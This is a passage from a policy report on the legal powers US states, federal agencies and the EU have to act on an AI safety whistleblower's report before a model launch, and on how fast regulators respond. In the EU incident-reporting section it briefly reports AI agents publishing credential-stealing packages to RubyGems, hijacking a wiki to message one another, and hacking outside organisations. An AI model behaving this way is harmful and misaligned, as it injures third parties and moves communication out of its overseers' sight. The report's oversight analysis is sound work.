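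This test is hard to meet when the disaster is unlikely. In the earlier example, a 90-day order was well worth issuing even though the chance of disaster in that time was only 3.9%, which few judges would call "likely". Officials could argue that publishing the weights is itself an irreparable harm, but they would still have to explain why publication would hurt anyone.

Congress wrote an easier test for the FTC. A court weighs the equities (fairness to both sides and to the public) and the Commission's chance of winning in the end. Many judges don't require separate proof of irreparable harm. Other agencies can't assume they will get the same treatment. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held the federal labour board to the ordinary test because Congress had not clearly given it a different one.

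California's courts are more favorable to governments in some cases. Judges normally weigh the chance of winning against the harm that each side would suffer before the trial. But under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if officials are enforcing a law that specifically provides for injunctions and show that they will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then has to compare the actual harm to each side.

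The Attorney General's best case would therefore combine the unfair competition law with a breach of the company's own framework. Officials would need to prove that the company promised not to release a model that failed a certain test, that the model failed it, and that the company was going to release the model anyway. They might not have to prove that an attack was likely. This is close to the standard of proof suggested earlier.

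Even a strong case can move too slowly to prevent harm. On 5 May 2020, California and three of its cities sued Uber and Lyft under the unfair competition law for treating drivers as contractors. A judge granted a preliminary injunction on 10 August, 97 days later. The appeal court kept the order on hold during the appeal and upheld it in October. In November, voters approved a measure that exempted the companies, and the injunction never took effect. On the same timeline, an AI model six weeks from launch when the suit was filed would have been on the market for almost eight weeks when the judge first ruled.

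Officials can also ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days, or hours if the danger is immediate. In federal court, an order made without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days, although the judge can extend it. That might be enough time to obtain the test records, but it isn't enough for three months of testing.

A company that plans to publish its weights might also argue that an order would violate its freedom of speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel accepted a similar argument about encryption code, but the court later withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case. The law is unsettled, so a careful judge might hesitate to decide the question quickly.

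### The stop powers that legislators dropped

Legislators in California and New York have considered laws that would have made these cases much easier. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Before training a covered model, developers would have had to build in the ability to shut it down completely. They would also have had to report safety incidents, including the theft of model weights, within 72 hours, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

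In August 2024 legislators weakened SB 1047 so that the Attorney General could seek the main penalties only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. But they kept the Attorney General's power to ask a court for an injunction. If the bill had become law, the engineer's report would have been evidence that the planned release was itself illegal, whatever the company had written in its framework. The Attorney General would still have had to persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable.

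Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, so it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models proved just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of the bill's scope, but not an argument against a stop power for the models it covered. Other critics objected more directly that "unreasonable risk" was too vague for developers to know in advance what they could release, especially if they wanted to publish weights and could not control how others used them.

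SB 53 came a year later and left out both the ban and the express power to seek an injunction against a release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded a much more modest committee amendment that would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The enacted text does not include that requirement, so an official who obtained a court order might not know whether the company could carry it out.

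New York followed a similar path. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's attorney general could have sued for an injunction or for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

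Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would replace much of its text with language modelled on SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does not ban unreasonably risky releases, and it caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later violations.

The amended RAISE Act is still stronger than SB 53 in some respects. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days. The Department of Financial Services, which will administer the act, can also write rules and might use them to demand more detailed safety frameworks. Bullock doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator could do this with much rigour for software companies in California. If it could, the frameworks would at least contain more promises that officials could enforce.

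New York's general whistleblower law also protects people, including contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if fewer than 50 lives are at stake. An engineer in New York can therefore report more kinds of danger with legal protection than one in California can, but New York officials have little more power than California's to stop those dangers.

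### Would the federal bills help?

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees of AI companies who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence authorization bill. The amendment would also cover contractors. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

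The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. A motion to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed despite a 50–46 vote in favour, according to POGO (2026), a watchdog group. Senators can't amend the bill on the floor unless it is brought there, so the whistleblower text would probably have to enter the final bill through negotiations between the two chambers. Congress still hadn't passed the bill in mid-November, when former congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged members in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to pass it without extra provisions on AI chips.

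Neither the original bill nor the amendment would give any agency power over a model. If Congress passed either one, more engineers might report dangers to federal officials, but those officials would have the same injunctions and export controls they have now.

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in 2026, is more ambitious. It would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, more like a regulator. Frontier developers would have to hire private organisations to check how well they control catastrophic risks, and CAISI would license these organisations and write rules for them. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, which had about $15 million in 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. More money and staff would help officials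 understand a report, which is useful even without a new power.

Experts who have read the draft disagree about whether it contains a stop power. Gillian Hadfield, a professor who helped develop the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the draft. Hadfield writes in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that state and federal attorneys general could ask a court to keep a product off the market once a verifier had judged it too dangerous. Bullock finds it unclear what happens when a company's safeguards turn out to be inadequate. CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but might not be able to make it follow the auditor's advice.

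Both could be right, since an agency may lack a power that a court has. Even on Hadfield's reading, a private verifier would make a finding before the lawsuit, and an engineer's report would matter mainly if the verifier used it to decide where to look. According to a Cato Institute summary, the draft would also require CAISI to brief Congress on the risk and incident reports it receives and to identify gaps in its legal authority. That provision is sensible, but it suggests that the sponsors expected gaps.

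The draft protects employees less than Grassley's bill does because it covers only those who report violations of federal law. Bullock points out that state laws already protect such reports in California and elsewhere. For three years, the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If a court decided that the block covered SB 53's whistleblower provisions, covered employees in California could lose their protection for reporting dangers that break no law and get little in return.

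The draft lost most of its Democratic support because it would block state laws, and by July 2026 it had little chance of advancing in that Congress. Its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately. One part became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would let the public report incidents to the government confidentially, but it has no whistleblower protections, so an employee could be fired for reporting. Like the other federal proposals, it had not become law by early December 2026.

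### Voluntary promises and a proposed power to block training

At the White House on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord that Trump described as "morally binding". The companies promised to adopt robust internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to evaluate the results, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk.

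The accord gives no official the power to stop a model, and nobody can sue a company just for ignoring it. It could still help the engineer. A board committee that receives a damning audit can postpone a launch the same day, without having to prove anything to a judge. And if a company falsely told its customers that it had an independent auditor, the FTC might be able to treat that as deception.

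Sceptics quoted by the Associated Press objected to the accord's vague wording and heavy reliance on self-policing. Their objection is strongest in the cases where a report to government would matter most, because the engineer goes to officials only after her executives have heard the warning and decided to continue. The accord left open the possibility that Congress would later turn the agreed steps into law.

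Two months later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His proposal would let government block risky training. It would also require frontier developers to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

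A power over training would reach further than anything in SB 1047 or the early RAISE Act, which concentrated on releases. It could stop a danger that arises during internal deployment, before the public knows a model exists. The proposed wait would also let an agency that needs 60 days to investigate finish before the company took the next step, as long as the report arrived at the start of the wait. Evaluators already working inside the company could check an engineer's claim without sending a records request that might identify her.

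David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests at the public's expense. The worry is reasonable because Anthropic can afford outside testers and resident evaluators far more easily than a new competitor. Officials who know little about frontier models would also depend on the leading companies to tell them which training is risky. A rule that slowed everybody down could also protect whichever company was ahead.

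However, the burden would fall first on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Legislators could also reduce the danger to competition by exempting smaller developers, as SB 53 already does for some of its duties. The objection is a better argument about who should write the rules and staff the agency than against stop power itself. Employees' reports would also help, because an agency that hears about a company's training runs only from its executives is much easier to capture than one that also hears from its engineers.

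## What European Union law lets regulators do with a report

European Union (EU) law expressly gives officials authority over AI models, which American law mostly does not. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive jurisdiction over companies that provide general-purpose models. The Commission delegates the work to its AI Office, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains.

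The strictest duties apply to providers of models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must test these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although its powers over models on the market before August 2025 start only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

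Suppose the safety engineer's employer also plans to launch its model in Europe, and she writes to the AI Office instead of calling California's hotline. The launch is 28 days away.

### Reporting to the AI Office

The AI Office launched an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. Contractors, shareholders and board members can use it as well as employees, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Whistleblowers can attach evidence such as test results and answer officials' follow-up questions through a secure inbox while staying anonymous, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Follow-up questions are valuable because a single anonymous message rarely contains everything officials need. People with no professional connection to an AI company must use a separate complaints channel and identify themselves.

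The tool accepts reports of violations, not of dangers in general. This limit matters less than it would in California, because mitigating systemic risks is a legal duty under the AI Act. If the engineer believes the company is about to release a model with an inadequate filter, she can report a suspected breach of that duty without having to find a commitment in the company's safety framework that it has broken.

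The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and it has covered reports under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Before then, people who used the EU's tool for reporting suspected AI Act violations depended mainly on anonymity, although the Directive already covered some AI-related reports about matters such as privacy or product safety, as BABL AI's *EU Launches Secure Whistleblower Tool to Report Suspected AI Act Violations* notes. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. If the company then fires the whistleblower, it has to prove that it had another reason.

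However, the Directive applies through the national laws of EU countries, and she probably works in California. A French or Irish court may have little power over an American employer that fires someone in San Francisco. SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General and to federal authorities, but it doesn't list foreign regulators. For most employees of the leading developers, anonymity may still be the best protection when they write to regulators in Brussels.

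The Directive normally requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six months if they can justify the delay. Feedback means telling the person who made the report what action the authority has taken or plans to take, and why. An authority can meet both deadlines without finishing its investigation, deciding whether the company broke the law or taking any action against it. In this example, the feedback could arrive two months after the launch.

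Even these deadlines bind only national authorities. The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies but leaves those bodies to set their own procedures. The Commission says the tool provides updates on a report's progress but gives no timetable.

The deadlines have a useful side effect, because the Directive protects people who go public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time. It also protects people who go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. An engineer four weeks from a dangerous launch might qualify, and publicity could persuade the company to wait even if the AI Office did nothing.

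### The Commission's ordinary powers

The Commission has a series of powers over providers, and it does not have to go to court to use them.

| Power | Condition | Company's procedural rights | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel alert (Article 90) | The panel suspects a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk | The alert must state facts and reasons | None for the Commission's response |
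| Request for information (Article 91) | Officials need it to assess compliance | The request must state its legal basis and purpose | The Commission sets one in each request |
| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | Existing information is insufficient, or officials want to investigate a systemic risk | The access request must give reasons, and the company can challenge an expert's independence | The Commission sets one for access |
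| Request to mitigate a risk (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | A hearing, except in urgent cases | Normally at least 10 working days for the company to respond |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | A hearing, except in urgent cases | Normally at least 10 working days for the company to respond |
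| Fine (Article 101) | The company broke the rules or ignored a request, intentionally or negligently | Preliminary findings, a chance to reply and court review | At least 21 days to reply; five years for the Commission to impose it |

Officials would probably start with a request for information under Article 91. They can demand the documents the Act requires the company to keep, along with anything else they need to check compliance. This helps protect the engineer. Since the company must document its safety testing anyway, officials can ask for all of that documentation without pointing to the one test she mentioned.

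Officials may not know how to interpret the answer, and the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, could help. If the panel sends the Commission an alert, the AI Office can use its other powers to look into the risk. The Act doesn't require the Commission to act on an alert, and officials can also look into a risk without one.

The power to evaluate a model is much stronger than anything in SB 53. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand as much access as the company gives its own employees, including to the model's weights. They can require the company to switch off logging of what they do. They can also appoint a member of the scientific panel to run the tests without holding a selection process, which could save weeks. The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model, but it doesn't need the company's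 consent. It could therefore repeat the engineer's test and see whether the filter holds.

Article 93 lets officials restrict, withdraw or recall a model if the measure is necessary and appropriate. They must evaluate the model before asking a company to mitigate a systemic risk, but the article does not require an evaluation before a restriction, withdrawal or recall. A company would no doubt argue that a recall cannot be necessary if nobody has tested the model, but officials could rely on the company's own test records.

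The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. Before making a request, it can open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to fix the problem during these talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. A company that wants to avoid a public recall has a good reason to offer a fix, so this may be the quickest way to change a launch.

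Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For any company with revenue above about $1.7 billion, a 3% fine exceeds the $50 million cost of delay in the earlier example. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information or blocking an evaluation, so a developer risks a fine by stalling until the launch is over.

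Companies also have rights in these proceedings. The industry group CCIA Europe (2026) asked for stronger rights of defence when the Commission consulted on the draft regulation. The draft gave companies at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, and the final version gives them 21. The response period delays fines but not stop orders, for which the Act uses the hearing rules of EU product safety law. Those rules let officials act first and hear the company afterwards if the danger is urgent.

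Without that exception, the timing in the engineer's case would be very tight. If officials asked for the records on the day her report arrived and gave the company 14 days to reply, a hearing of 10 working days would use up the remaining two weeks, leaving no time to read the records, let alone test the model.

### Interim orders

Under its implementing regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026, the European Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings against a company. It must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It also needs a *prima facie* finding that the company has broken the Act, meaning that a first look at the evidence suggests a breach.

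This is close to the interim order that the timing model supported. Officials do not have to prove that a disaster is likely, which they might have to do under the *Winter* test in American courts. The company could challenge the order in the EU's courts and ask them to suspend it, but the order would take effect first.

Article 70 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission a similar power. The Commission can order interim measures against a very large platform or search engine if there is a *prima facie* infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to users. An order lasts for a fixed period, which the Commission can renew, and a platform that disobeys risks a fine of up to 6% of its turnover.

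The power to order interim measures against platforms has a firmer legal basis, because the European Parliament and the EU's member governments wrote it into the law itself. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models don't mention interim measures. The Commission added them in a regulation meant to set out procedures, and EU courts don't let it use such regulations to supplement or amend the law they implement. A developer could argue that blocking a launch before proceedings begin is a new power rather than a procedural detail. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the borrowed hearing rules already allow urgent action. This seems a good answer, but no EU court has ruled on it.

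It is also unclear what happens to a developer that disobeys an interim order. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer for ignoring a measure under Article 93 but doesn't mention interim orders. Officials could avoid the problem by also basing the order on Article 93.

A credible threat of suspension can be enough to make a company stop. In April 2024 the Commission announced that it intended to suspend a rewards programme in the TikTok Lite app, which officials feared was addictive, and gave the company two days to respond. TikTok suspended the programme within that time. People in France and Spain were already using it, so the Commission interrupted the programme rather than preventing it. But the case shows that the Commission can act quickly when the evidence is easy to understand and the company would rather give way than fight.

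### Does the Act reach a model before its release?

All of this helps prevent harm only if the Commission can act before a company releases its model, and lawyers disagree about whether it can.

On the narrow reading, the Act regulates products, so a model falls outside it until the company places it on the EU market. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* takes this view of when a provider's duties begin. The Act's text supports this reading. Article 2 applies the law to companies that place general-purpose models on the market, and it excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service. A separate exemption covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development.

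The exclusion for testing doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this rule applies when a model escapes a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial to gather data about how a system performs, which does not fit an accident well. The company would argue that the exclusion still applies because it was testing in a laboratory when something went wrong.

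The broad reading starts from the duty to mitigate systemic risks, which expressly includes risks from a model's development. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says that providers' obligations apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. Its 2025 guidelines take the same position and treat later versions that a company builds from the same pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle. If the engineer's model is an upgrade of one that Europeans already use, the Commission could argue that the model is already on the market.

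The Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. According to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, they must complete the full risk assessment two weeks before a European launch. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, and the Code's commitments apply only to companies that have signed it.

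The EU AI Act may also cover models that companies use internally. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and some models never leave the company (Pistillo, 2025). *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo's memo for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act covers internal deployment unless the model serves only scientific research, but probably doesn't cover testing before internal deployment. The Act's wording complicates the case for covering internal deployment, because it refers to a company putting an AI *system* into service for its own use, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only placing them on the market. Apollo Research answers that developers build their internal models into systems, and that one of the Act's recitals then treats the model as being on the market.

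The same recital, however, excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this covers a model that only helps its researchers. Officials could reply that a model that writes much of the next product's code is essential to that product. The Act also refers to a company's own use "in the Union", so a model used only by employees in California is harder to regulate than one that staff in Paris also use.

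*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) notes that some authors take a position between these readings. They think a model headed for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, but that regulators cannot enforce this until launch. This compromise would be bad for prevention. Officials could spend the four weeks preparing an order and issue it on launch day, which would be only a few hours late for an online service but too late for published weights.

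The power to issue interim orders depends on the same dispute, because the Commission needs an apparent infringement before it can use that power. On the broad reading, a company that prepares to release a model with inadequate safeguards may already have broken its duty to mitigate risks. The implementing regulation's reference to preventing a model "from being made available on the market" could then allow the Commission to block a launch. On the narrow reading, the company can't have broken that duty before release, and the phrase means only that officials can stop further distribution of a model already on sale.

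The broad reading fits the law's purpose better, since it would be strange to require companies to reduce the risks of development but forbid anyone to check until development is over. Still, the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, whom Soares quotes, sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. A developer with a lot of money at stake would have good reason to take the question to court.

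A valid order would also apply only in the EU. The Commission can keep a model off the EU market, but the company could launch it in the United States on schedule, and anyone in Europe could download weights published there. Restricting sales doesn't necessarily change what a company does internally either. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have shut down one model and are using another. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which other measures they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem.

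### What counts as a serious incident

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The definition of "serious" therefore largely determines whether officials learn about near misses, which are events that could have caused great harm but didn't.

The Act counts an incident as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of four results: death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this list for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as software in a medical device, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. Herbosch says that "property" seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, a model could break into another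 company's servers and its developer would have nothing to report if nobody was hurt and nothing was physically damaged.

The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice fill part of this gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks and cases in which a person or the model itself copies the model's weights. The Code gives signatories five days to report such a breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident. A developer following the Code would have to report the theft of its best model to the AI Office within five days, whereas SB 53 would not require a report unless someone was injured.

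OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how much discretion the unclear definition gives the company. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The company filed no incident report, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It did report that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki to pass messages to one another, although that case fits the Code's categories less well. The Commission would not say when it received the wiki report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot judge whether the report came in time to be useful.

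Herbosch wants the Commission to state that attacks by a model count, and to include near misses that reveal a material increase in systemic risk. Regulators would then get warnings earlier. But if companies face large fines for failing to report a vaguely defined event, they may report everything, and a small office could miss the important warning among hundreds of trivial ones. A list of observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, would prevent much of this over-reporting. Herbosch also suggests protecting companies from penalties when they report, as aviation regulators do.

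As in California, the engineer's failed test would probably not count as an incident. The company's risk assessment should mention the result, but the people who write it answer to the executives who want to launch.

### Europe and California compared

If an engineer's warning reached the right officials in the EU and California on the same day, the European officials could do more with it, because they could test the model and order the company to keep it off the EU market without going to court. But an engineer in San Francisco would have firmer legal protection if she reported to California. The best outcome might combine California's protection with the EU's powers, since the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements.

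But Europe's power to stop a frontier model before it causes harm remains untested. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies, a spokesperson said (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the legal powers are sufficient but that the AI Office needs more political backing, money and technical expertise to use them immediately. If he is right, a European engineer's warning is now more likely to fail because the AI Office lacks the staff or the will to act than because the law is too weak.

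## How long agencies take and how fast AI development moves

Brando Benifei doubted whether the AI Office could use its powers immediately, and the office is too new for anyone to have measured its response time. Three older American agencies have long records of handling warnings from insiders. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices financial markets, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants. Their response times range from under a week to nearly three years, partly because they stop measuring at very different points in the process.

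### How quickly OSHA reaches a hazard

OSHA handled 30,887 hazard complaints in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. In 99% of cases it began an on-site inspection within five working days or an inquiry within one, according to OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. The Occupational Safety and Health Act sets no fixed number of days for responding, so the five-day limit is the agency's own target.

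This response time is short enough for almost any danger in the timing model, but it covers only the period before OSHA starts work, and the hazard may still be there. In an inquiry, OSHA often just contacts the employer, which investigates itself and reports back. An AI regulator that worked this way would rely on executives at the safety engineer's company to judge whether their filter was good enough.

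The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Better Address Complaints and Referrals for Increased Worker Safety* (2023) examined 100 cases drawn at random from three OSHA regions, 70 of which had led to an inspection. In 41 of those, the employer had a violation to correct. Five employers corrected it during the inspection and 16 more did so by their deadline. Seven sent proof late, eight files contained no proof, and five employers were contesting the case. OSHA could show a timely correction in about half of the 41 cases. The auditors did not project this share nationwide, and some employers without paperwork may have fixed the problem promptly.

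The measured length of a delay can depend heavily on which end date is used, as one OSHA case shows. On 4 February 2020, OSHA received a complaint that workers in a trench had no protection against a cave-in. It gave the employer until 8 April, 64 days after the complaint, to fix the problem. The employer fixed it but sent no proof until 2 July, so the auditors counted up to 149 days of possible exposure. OSHA objected that they had confused the date of the paperwork with the date of the repair. The objection is fair, but OSHA had no evidence of an earlier date, and even 64 days is a long time to leave workers in a trench that could collapse at any moment.

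The number of federal OSHA inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Barab (2026), a former deputy head of the agency. OSHA carried out 30,283 inspections in fiscal 2025 and planned 20,855 for fiscal 2026. It also wants to let employers respond to certain complaints before an inspector visits, which would save staff time but give a dishonest employer a warning.

### The slower clock for retaliation

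If the employer fires the worker for complaining, she can file a second complaint with OSHA. Investigators then decide whether the employer retaliated and what it owes her. Many of the laws that OSHA enforces give investigators 30, 60 or 90 days from her second complaint to reach a finding, but the agency faces few consequences for missing the deadline.

In 2020 these investigations took an average of 279 days, 41 days longer than in a 2015 audit, according to the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group. In the region that includes California, 88% of sampled cases exceeded the legal limit, by an average of 634 days, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2021). Investigators in that region had about twice the national average caseload.

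In fiscal 2025, special OSHA teams worked through the oldest cases, and the average age of a pending case fell from more than 180 days to 151. That age counts only the time so far. If every case took equally long and new ones arrived steadily, the average pending case would be halfway through, so an average age of 151 days would mean about 300 days from start to finish. The true average duration is probably lower, because a few very old cases raise the average age. The average age of pending internal reviews of rejected complaints also fell, from 332 days to 85.

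These figures matter for AI because the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would have employees file complaints with the same department, and let them go to federal court if it hadn't decided within 180 days. The Trump administration has proposed moving 24 of the 25 whistleblower laws that OSHA enforces to a new Office of Civil Rights, which might handle AI cases too. Either way, an engineer fired in week three would probably wait most of a year for a finding.

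A quicker finding on a retaliation complaint would help the worker who filed it, but it wouldn't make the model any safer. The speed of these cases can still affect safety, because OSHA warns that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards. A retaliation complaint can also lead to an inspection, since OSHA's manual lists a request from its whistleblower staff among the reasons to inspect a workplace.

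### Why the SEC takes about two years

An employee of an AI company could go to the SEC if the company had misled investors about its safety work. The SEC measures how long a case takes from the day its staff open an inquiry or investigation to the day they file an enforcement action. In fiscal 2018 the average was 25 months, against a target of 20, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Failing in RIA Enforcement Duties* (2019). In fiscal 2020 the average was 24.1 months and the median 21.6, while complex financial fraud and disclosure cases averaged 34 months, according to SEC figures quoted in Zuckerman Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program*. The SEC (2026) gave no new average with its fiscal 2025 results but wrote that fraud cases often take two years or more.

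These figures leave out the time between a tip and the opening of a case, so a whistleblower would wait longer. No law requires the SEC to act on a tip by a certain date. Once staff formally warn a company that they plan to recommend charges, they have 180 days to file or drop the case, but senior officials can extend the deadline.

The averages also cover only cases that ended in an action, and most tips don't lead to one. The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025 and filed 303 standalone actions, or about one for every 177. It closed another 1,095 matters after investigating them. The ratio of tips to actions is crude because several tips can concern the same fraud and some cases start without a tip.

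The SEC can move much faster when the evidence is simple. It charged Tesla's chief executive seven weeks after he posted a misleading tweet about taking the company private, according to the SEC's list of its accomplishments. The main evidence was public, and any lawyer at the agency could understand it. The case against Luckin Coffee, which had invented much of its revenue, took nearly nine months from the day the conduct became public. In both cases investors had already traded on false information, so acting quickly mostly helped hold those responsible to account.

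The SEC's slowness is weak evidence about how quickly an AI safety agency would act. In most of its cases, the SEC must prove past wrongdoing with evidence that will stand up in court, whereas an official deciding whether to delay a launch needs to know whether an AI model's safety filter works. The SEC's record is a better guide to how long it would take to penalise an AI company for lying about the filter.

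Whistleblowers whose tips lead to large penalties also wait for their reward. In 2022, a final decision took more than a year on average, down from nearly four years before late 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022). This wait begins after the enforcement case ends, so it doesn't affect how soon the fraud stops.

### How the NRC handles allegations

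The NRC calls a report of a possible safety problem an allegation, whether it comes from a plant employee or a neighbour. A review board normally discusses it within 30 days, or sooner if the danger seems urgent. The agency's long-standing targets are to close 90% of technical allegations within 150 days and all of them within 360. An allegation counts as closed when staff have finished their evaluation and told the person who reported the problem what they concluded. The targets are internal goals that reflect what managers consider feasible, and actual averages may differ.

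The NRC can act sooner to protect the public by issuing orders that take effect immediately. Its resident inspectors, who are stationed at every operating nuclear power plant, can sometimes check a claim the same day. A nuclear worker who suffers retaliation has to go to the Department of Labor for reinstatement or back pay, although the NRC can separately fine the plant's owner.

| Type of case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Legal deadline | Typical time |
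|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA hazard complaint | Complaint arrives | Inspection or inquiry begins | No fixed number of days | Inspection within 5 working days or inquiry within 1, in 99% of cases (fiscal 2025) |
| OSHA retaliation complaint | Complaint arrives | Investigators reach a finding | Often 30, 60 or 90 days | 279 days on average (2020) |
| SEC enforcement case | Staff open an inquiry or investigation | SEC files an action | None for acting on a tip | Median 21.6 months, average 24.1 (fiscal 2020) |
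| NRC technical allegation | Allegation arrives | Staff report their conclusion | None; internal targets only | Target of 150 days for 90% of cases |

The response time that matters most for prevention runs from the arrival of a warning to a change at the company, and none of these figures measures it. OSHA's hazard figure ends before the company makes a change, and the SEC's begins after the warning arrives.

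### Which delays could experts shorten?

A response has up to five stages: triage, obtaining evidence, technical analysis, a legal decision and an appeal.

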